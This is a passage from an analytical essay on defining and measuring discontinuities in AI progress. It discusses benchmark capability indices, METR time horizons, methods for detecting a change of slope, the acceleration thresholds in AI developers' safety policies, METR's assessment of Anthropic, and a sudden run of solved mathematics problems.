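A gradual but explosive process can also fail the test. AI Impacts concedes that an intelligence explosion "would not strictly be a discontinuity", because each step would be only a little faster than the last. For example, the hyperbola 5,000/(50 − *t*) starts at 100 and becomes infinite in year 50. It doubles from 2,500 in year 48 to 5,000 in year 49. Up to year 48 its average doubling time is 10.3 years, so that one year brings 10.3 years of growth at the earlier average rate, a jump of 9.3 years. The jumps in earlier years are all smaller.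 Someone who checked every year, using average growth since the start as the baseline, would find no ten-year discontinuity before the formula broke down.

So a jump ahead of a trend is neither necessary nor sufficient for a singularity. It could still be part of a definition if other conditions excluded the ships and pyramids.

Breadth is the easiest of these to measure. AI Impacts argues that an important new technology should produce a jump in some broad metric that people already tracked, such as the ability to turn resources into profit. Another approach is to count how many unrelated metrics jump at once. The average trend in the study had about one large robust jump per thousand years, or about a 1 percent chance per decade. If 38 trends jumped independently at that rate, the chance of five or more jumping in the same decade would be about 4 in 100,000, so such a cluster would be very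 unlikely to be a coincidence. A rise in the number of solved mathematics problems, however large, would count as only one metric out of 38.

Choosing unrelated metrics is difficult. Four of the ten events in the study came from three closely related records for crossing the Atlantic. A forecaster who filled the list with similar metrics could make any invention appear to have broad effects.

Requiring persistence would exclude the first telegraph cable, which failed after about a month. It is less clear whether it would exclude the pyramids. The tallest held the height record for nearly four thousand years, until Lincoln Cathedral surpassed it in 1311, so the achievement outlasted the rapid progress. The test series has the same ambiguity. The index never falls, but its lead over the old trend shrinks from 95 years in year 105 to 80 in year 120, and disappears in year 200. A definition has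 to specify whether the level, the lead or the faster growth must last. If faster growth must last for generations, the break is a new growth mode, like farming or industry, rather than a jump.

The remaining condition, consequences, is the one people mostly have in mind and the hardest to state. AI Impacts lists some consequences that would make a jump in AI matter, such as one party gaining a decisive advantage over all others, but these depend on much more than the size of the jump. Nuclear weapons increased the destructive power a single aircraft could carry and transformed relations between states, yet the researchers found no clear sign that they were a cheaper source of explosive power than conventional explosives. Penicillin saved many lives, but the researchers found no discontinuity in American deaths from syphilis, one of the diseases it cured. Those deaths were already falling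 fast, and the previous drug also worked, though it was much more unpleasant to take.

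## Discontinuity as a faster rate of AI progress

AI Impacts looked for single leaps, but many people who measure AI now look at whether machines gain more ability in a year than they used to. Anthropic and OpenAI have both written thresholds for such acceleration into their safety policies, and in November 2026 Anthropic announced that it had met its threshold. Applying these thresholds requires a scale for comparing one year's progress with another's.

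### One scale for many benchmarks

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule. No single benchmark can show a long trend, because early models all score near zero on a hard one and later models all score near 100 percent on an easy one. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, combined 38 benchmarks into one scale, using 1,324 scores from 179 models. They assumed that a model's score on a benchmark is

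score = σ(α(*C* − *D*))

Here *C* is the model's capability, *D* is the benchmark's difficulty and α is how steeply scores rise with capability on that benchmark. The function σ(*x*) = 1/(1 + *e*^(−*x*)) is an S-shaped curve from 0 to 1 with σ(0) = 0.5, so a model whose capability equals the difficulty scores 50 percent. A computer searches for the values of *C*, *D* and α that best reproduce all the scores. Models tested on both an easy and a hard benchmark connect the two, so researchers can compare an old model with a new one even if the two share no benchmark.

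The scores don't determine where zero is on this scale or how big a unit is. Adding 5 to every capability and every difficulty, for example, changes none of the predictions. Ho and colleagues therefore set the scale by giving WinoGrande, a test of everyday reasoning, a difficulty of 0 and a steepness of 1. On this scale, GPT-4 (2023) has a capability of 1.60 and GPT-5 (2025) has 2.65. The formula predicts WinoGrande scores of 83 and 93 percent for the two models. On a benchmark with a difficulty of 2.65 and a steepness of 4, it predicts about 1 and 50 percent. The best models gained about 0.55 units a year, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 0.45 to 0.67.

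Two speeds can be compared even when they are measured in an arbitrary unit, because their ratio doesn't depend on the unit. A car that goes twice as fast as another in kilometres per hour also goes twice as fast in miles per hour.

The comparison depends on the shape of the scale because, as Thorstad noted, exponential growth accelerates in absolute terms but not in relative ones. The same problem affects the capability index. If researchers replaced *C* with *e*^*C* and adjusted the S-curve to match, they would predict the same scores, but a steady gain of 0.55 units a year would become a slope that grows by 73 percent every year. Any reason for choosing one version over the other must therefore come from something other than the benchmark scores.

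### Measuring ability in human working time

METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley that evaluates AI models, uses a more familiar unit. In 2025 Thomas Kwa and colleagues at METR timed skilled people on a range of tasks, mostly in software, and gave the same tasks to AI models. A model's time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, that it completes half the time. If the horizon is *h* and a task takes people a time *t*, the model's chance of success is roughly

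σ(β(log₂ *h* − log₂ *t*))

where β is how quickly success falls off with length. With β = 1, a model with a one-hour horizon succeeds at 88 percent of fifteen-minute tasks and 12 percent of four-hour tasks.

This is the same S-curve as before, with the logarithm of human time in place of difficulty. Unlike an index point, an hour means something without reference to any benchmark. Ho and colleagues checked how well the two measures agree and found that capability predicts the logarithm of the time horizon well, with an *R*² of 0.85 (1 would be a perfect fit). Their conversion formula, in minutes, is

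time horizon = *e*^(3.69*C* − 4.58)

This gives about 4 minutes for GPT-4 and 3 hours for GPT-5. A gain of 0.55 units a year multiplies the horizon by 7.6, so it doubles about every four months. Task length therefore grows exponentially when the capability index rises in a straight line, without accelerating. If the slope of the line doubled, the horizon would double every two months.

The agreement is a good reason to prefer this version of the index. It doesn't show that the index measures ability in general, since both measures rely on tasks with clear instructions and answers that researchers can score. A ten-minute task may also be harder for a model than a two-hour one if the short task requires accurate visual perception.

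### Detecting a change of slope

To find an acceleration, Ho and colleagues fit two straight lines that meet at a corner. A computer calculates the date of the corner and both slopes, and the researchers count an acceleration if the second slope is at least twice the first.

They tested this on synthetic data, where they knew the right answer. With moderate noise, the method detected a doubling of the slope two to three months after it began. But it also detected accelerations in 38 percent of the series that had none, and this rate ranged from 14 to 54 percent depending on the noise and the length of the record. If one period in ten contained a real acceleration and the method detected all of them, it would flag 10 real cases and about 34 false ones in every 100 periods. Only 23 percent of the flagged periods would then contain a real acceleration. The researchers recommend using the method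 to decide what to investigate, alongside other evidence.

In the real data, the corner came in April 2024, when the slope rose from 0.352 to 0.689 units a year. That is a factor of 1.95, just short of the threshold. The doubling time of METR's time horizons also fell in 2024, from seven months to four, a speed-up of 1.75. The two results agree, but they are partly based on the same models. The cause is also uncertain. Reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer, are the obvious candidate, but the first of them came out about five months after the corner.

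A trend can also get steeper without any developer speeding up. Todd (2026), in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, gives an example from revenue. The combined revenue of the leading AI companies, not counting Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025, and was growing at an annual rate of 8-fold in early 2026. OpenAI had been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic tenfold, so the total could accelerate as Anthropic's share rose, even if each company grew at a constant rate. Similarly, a capability index that tracks only the best model at each date can get steeper when a developer with a faster rate of improvement takes the lead, even if no developer has changed pace.

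### Thresholds in developers' safety policies

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) described how the company planned to handle catastrophic risks from its models, including the risk that AI speeds up AI research so much that safety work can't keep up. The higher of its two thresholds for AI research was based on effective training compute, which is the computing power used to train a model, adjusted for improvements in algorithms. The threshold would be reached if the effective compute of the world's most capable model grew as much in one year as it had in two average years between early 2018 and early 2024. Anthropic estimated the average growth at 35-fold a year, so the threshold was 35², or roughly a thousandfold, in one year.

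In February, Anthropic (2026) replaced this policy with version 3.0, in which the test was whether AI could "compress two years of 2018 – 2024 AI progress into a single year". Readers pointed out that this could mean either twice the progress in AI capabilities or twice the productivity per researcher. In version 3.1, Anthropic specified that it meant aggregate capabilities. The current version, 3.4, took effect on July 8 (Anthropic, 2026).

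Making researchers faster doesn't speed up progress by the same factor, because the slowest tasks limit the pace, as weak links do in economic growth. If AI did three-quarters of the work instantly and left the rest unchanged, a project would go only four times as fast.

The April 2025 version of OpenAI's policy, the Preparedness Framework, sets fully automated AI research as its most serious threshold for self-improvement. It gives two alternative signs of this. One is an AI agent that outperforms human research scientists. The other is that, for several months, a new generation of models takes a fifth as long to develop as equivalent progress took in 2024. OpenAI's example of a generation was the step from o1 to o3, which would then take about four weeks.

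| | Anthropic, 2025 | Anthropic, 2026 | OpenAI, 2025 (second sign) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quantity | Effective training compute of the world's best model | Aggregate AI capabilities | Time to develop a new generation of models |
| Baseline | Early 2018 to early 2024, about 35-fold a year | 2018 to 2024 | 2024 |
| Threshold | Twice the rate | Twice the rate | Five times the rate |
| Window | One year | One year | Several months |

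All three come closer to an operational definition than anything in the literature on the singularity, since each has an entry for all four requirements. The weakest entry is the quantity in Anthropic's 2026 policy, because "aggregate AI capabilities" doesn't specify an index, although capabilities are closer than computing power to what people care about.

On the capability index, the policy's threshold could be 0.7 or 1.2 units a year, depending on how one measures past progress. Before April 2024 the best models gained 0.352 units a year. If that represents progress from 2018 to 2024, the threshold is twice that rate, or 0.70 units a year. The slope from April 2024 onwards was 0.69, so the industry would have almost met the threshold in 2024, when AI did very little of the research. The threshold is higher if one starts from Anthropic's estimate of 35-fold growth in effective compute.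 By the central estimate of Ho and colleagues, each tenfold increase in compute adds about 0.39 units, so 35-fold growth adds 0.6 units a year and the threshold is 1.2.

OpenAI's example is easier to convert. On the index, o1 scores 2.28 and o3 scores 2.51 at their highest settings. At 0.55 units a year, that gain of 0.23 takes five months. A fifth of that is about four weeks, which matches OpenAI's estimate. "Several months" is vague and could reasonably mean three or nine.

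The test series meets both companies' thresholds if progress is measured in doublings of the index. On the old trend, the index completes a tenth of a doubling in two years. A one-year period contains that much progress once it includes about 19 days of the new growth, so the series meets Anthropic's threshold of a doubled rate less than three weeks after year 100. OpenAI's fivefold rate would take several months to confirm. The ambiguity about baselines matters when the speed-up is close to two, but it makes no difference here because the speed-up is 20-fold.

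### METR's assessment of Anthropic

From August 12 to October 29, 2026, a METR team equivalent to two and a half full-time people examined whether AI was accelerating research at Anthropic. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the team interviewed about fifteen employees and studied internal data on benchmarks, training compute, staff numbers and AI use. The team concluded in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR added that a speedup closer to 1.3 times or 3 times wouldn't be surprising.

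The main measurement was a change in slope on Anthropic's own version of the capability index. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) explains that METR dated models by when most Anthropic employees got access, so the record included models the company hadn't released. METR didn't test those models itself.

| Estimate of the speed-up since October 2025 | Value |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's models, main analysis | 1.9 |
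| 95 percent confidence interval | 1.5 to 2.8 |
| Range across other reasonable ways to do the analysis | 1.1 to 2.9 |
| Models from all developers | 1.4 |
| Highest estimates in informal staff polls | 12 |

EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026) reports that METR gave little weight to the staff polls because staff had answered quickly. In a review of an earlier Anthropic risk report, METR (2026) had already criticised a staff survey for its small sample and coarse questions, and noted that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no".

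The lower figure for all developers is harder to dismiss. METR offered two explanations. The first is that Anthropic's earlier models may have been better than their scores suggested, in which case part of the acceleration comes from a baseline that is too low. The second is that other companies may tune their models more closely to benchmarks. METR also warned that Anthropic might have recently tuned its models this way, which would inflate the estimate.

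METR was confident that faster growth in training compute hadn't caused the acceleration, and guessed that AI was responsible for about 80 percent of it. METR had no decisive evidence for this figure, and Anthropic's staff disagreed among themselves. If AI accounts for 80 percent of the rise from 1 to 1.9, then AI alone raised the rate to about 1.7, which is below two. Using an older baseline raises the estimate. METR compared the recent pace with that of March 2024 to October 2025, whereas Anthropic's threshold refers to 2018 to 2024. Multiplying METR's 1.9 by the industry-wide speed-up of 1.95 in April 2024 gives a pace about 3.7 times the older one. This result is rough because it mixes two indices and two sets of models, but it shows that the gap between the baselines matters more than METR's margin of error.

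Another problem is saturation, when the best models score close to a benchmark's maximum. Bot Mutiny notes that METR saw this happening to more and more of Anthropic's benchmarks. On a benchmark with a steepness of 1, a model 4 units above the difficulty scores 98.2 percent and one 5 units above scores 99.3. A few errors in the answer key could hide that one-unit difference, which is almost two years of progress at the usual rate. Saturation therefore usually hides progress, and the true acceleration may be larger than measured.

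The combined index lets researchers respond by adding harder benchmarks. But few models have done well on the newest benchmarks, so it is uncertain how hard those benchmarks are, and the index depends on them once the older ones stop being informative. Two weeks after the assessment, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported in another METR publication, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, that the abilities most relevant to AI research were growing fast and becoming harder to measure.

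Outsiders can't check most of this. Anthropic had the right to remove non-public information, and METR wrote that the company removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said the details could accelerate other developers. METR published a list of the kinds of evidence involved, including estimates of algorithmic progress, certain intermediate measurements, and details about bottlenecks. The redactions don't make the estimate wrong, and METR took no payment from Anthropic for the work. But the test isn't fully operational if only METR and Anthropic have the facts. A second auditor with the same access could at least test whether the verdict depends on the auditor.

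### Meeting a threshold in advance

Anthropic said in its public risk report in August that AI had made its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa describes the private version as less definite. Its central estimate was slightly below two, which Anthropic thought was more likely too high than too low, though it considered a true figure above two plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the leading indicators in that version. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models of July 15 was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold.

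On November 10 Anthropic told investors that it had met the threshold. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) quotes the filing, in which Anthropic based this claim on "what we expect from future models" and its overall rate of progress, not on observations of current models. A day earlier, the company had said in the documentation for its new model, Claude Mythos 5.2, that this model didn't meet the threshold, though it was uncertain. Zinner points out that both statements can be true, because one is about a single model and the other is about where research is heading.

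The 2025 policy already counted a doubling if Anthropic either observed or projected it. Counting projections makes sense because it takes months to detect a change of slope and a full year to complete a one-year window. A company that waited for the measurement would begin its precautions after the acceleration they were meant to address.

But the change makes the criterion much less measurable. A statement about the past year is already true or false when someone makes it, and anyone with the data can check it. A company's expectation depends on its judgement, so two well-informed people with the same data can disagree about whether the threshold has been met without either making a mistake. Anthropic can also truthfully say that it has met the threshold even if the expected acceleration never comes. The announcement is evidence of what informed people predict, and only indirectly of whether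 a discontinuity has occurred.

An expectation can be checked if it has a number and a date. Anthropic could name an index, state how many points its best model will gain by November 2027, and say which result would show that it was wrong. In the test series, a forecaster who announces in year 99 that growth is about to speed up is right. A forecaster who has announced the same thing every year since year 50 is also right in year 99, and only a deadline would distinguish the two.

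### Thirty-two mathematics problems

The clearest break in any record of AI progress in 2026 is probably in mathematics. *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026) ranked open problems by how often papers mention them and counted how many of the top 100 had been solved. In the previous six months, 32 were solved, more than from 1992 to 2025 combined. The earlier record for a single year was four. One of the 32 was the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about how prime numbers are distributed, which Levent Alpöge of Anthropic proved on November 20 with the company's internal models.

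If mathematicians solved at most 31 of these problems in the 34 years from 1992 to 2025, they solved at most 0.91 a year. At that rate, 32 solutions would have taken at least 35.1 years. They actually took half a year, so the jump is at least 34.6 years on AI Impacts' years-of-progress measure. AI Impacts would class this as a moderate discontinuity. It would be a large one only if mathematicians had solved ten or fewer of the problems in those 34 years.

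Chance can't explain the result, because even at the record pace of four a year, one would expect only two solutions in six months. The size of the jump depends on how often one counts, as it did for books. If the solutions are spread evenly over the six months, there are a little over five a month, and each month brings a jump of only 5.8 years, which is too small to count as a discontinuity.

Among the top 300 problems, counterexamples made up a fifth of the AI results, compared with a quarter of the human results of the past decade. So the data don't support the idea that AI solved an easier kind of problem, for instance by searching for counterexamples, where a single case is enough to refute a conjecture.

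According to djbinder, the event has no precedent in the history of science, and the closest comparison may be what happened to professional Go players after the computer program AlphaGo beat the best of them. Go players can keep competing with one another however strong the machines become, but a theorem stays proved, and others can build on it. Mathematicians had already proved hundreds of results by assuming the Riemann hypothesis, and all of these became unconditional at once.

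This is a real difference, but it doesn't show that a break in mathematics is a break in history. Mathematics is unusually well suited to machines. A computer can check a proof written in the formal language Lean, whoever wrote it, and a mathematician needs no laboratory, patients or customers. These features also make mathematics a good example of the well-specified tasks to which METR restricted its estimate. The count of solved problems and the slope of the index both reflect work in which success is easy to recognise, so they are not independent signs of a general acceleration.

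We would learn much more about history from a field without these advantages. New drugs have to go through years of trials, so a 34-year jump in the number of curable diseases would mean that AI had overcome a kind of obstacle that mathematics doesn't have. Until then, the count supports the narrower conclusion that forecasts for other fields deserve less trust if they rest on similar records. Anyone who had extrapolated the 34-year record in early 2026 would have been wrong by a factor of about seventy.

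### Whether a faster rate can last

The rate in mathematics can't continue, at least on this list, because at most 68 of the hundred problems are left. At 32 every six months, they would run out in about thirteen months. New problems are easy to invent, but Tao (2026) argues that good ones are scarce and that people are using them up like a non-renewable resource. Finding a remote digit of pi, for example, would be a new problem, but the answer would teach mathematicians nothing. A count of solved problems will therefore probably rise steeply and then plateau, as the test series did, even if the machines keep improving.

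A faster rate on a capability index could end for other reasons. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* analyses Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model from spring 2026 that was far ahead of the trend, and suggests that the model may simply have been larger than its predecessors. If so, progress could slow again once computing power returns to its usual trend. Part of the jump may also come from Anthropic's internal benchmarks, which the company might optimise for more than outsiders' tests.

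Taken at face value, eight months of progress in two is a jump of six months. AI Impacts requires a jump of ten years, twenty times as much, before calling it even moderate. Tests based on the rate of progress are thus calibrated very differently from tests based on the size of a jump. At twice the old rate, AI gains one year on the old trend every year, so it takes ten years to get ten years ahead. At OpenAI's fivefold rate, it takes two and a half years. A single year at twice the old rate can therefore meet Anthropic's threshold while putting AI only one year ahead of the old trend.

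That is a reasonable place for a warning, because a safety team that has planned for two years of work and gets one is already in trouble. A historian would also want to know how long the faster rate lasted. If the rate falls back after one year, AI stays a year ahead of the old trend and the episode has little historical importance. If each doubling of the rate helps to bring about the next, as Good expected, the same first year is the start of an intelligence explosion. Through the end of that year, the index would look the same in both cases, with a single change of slope.
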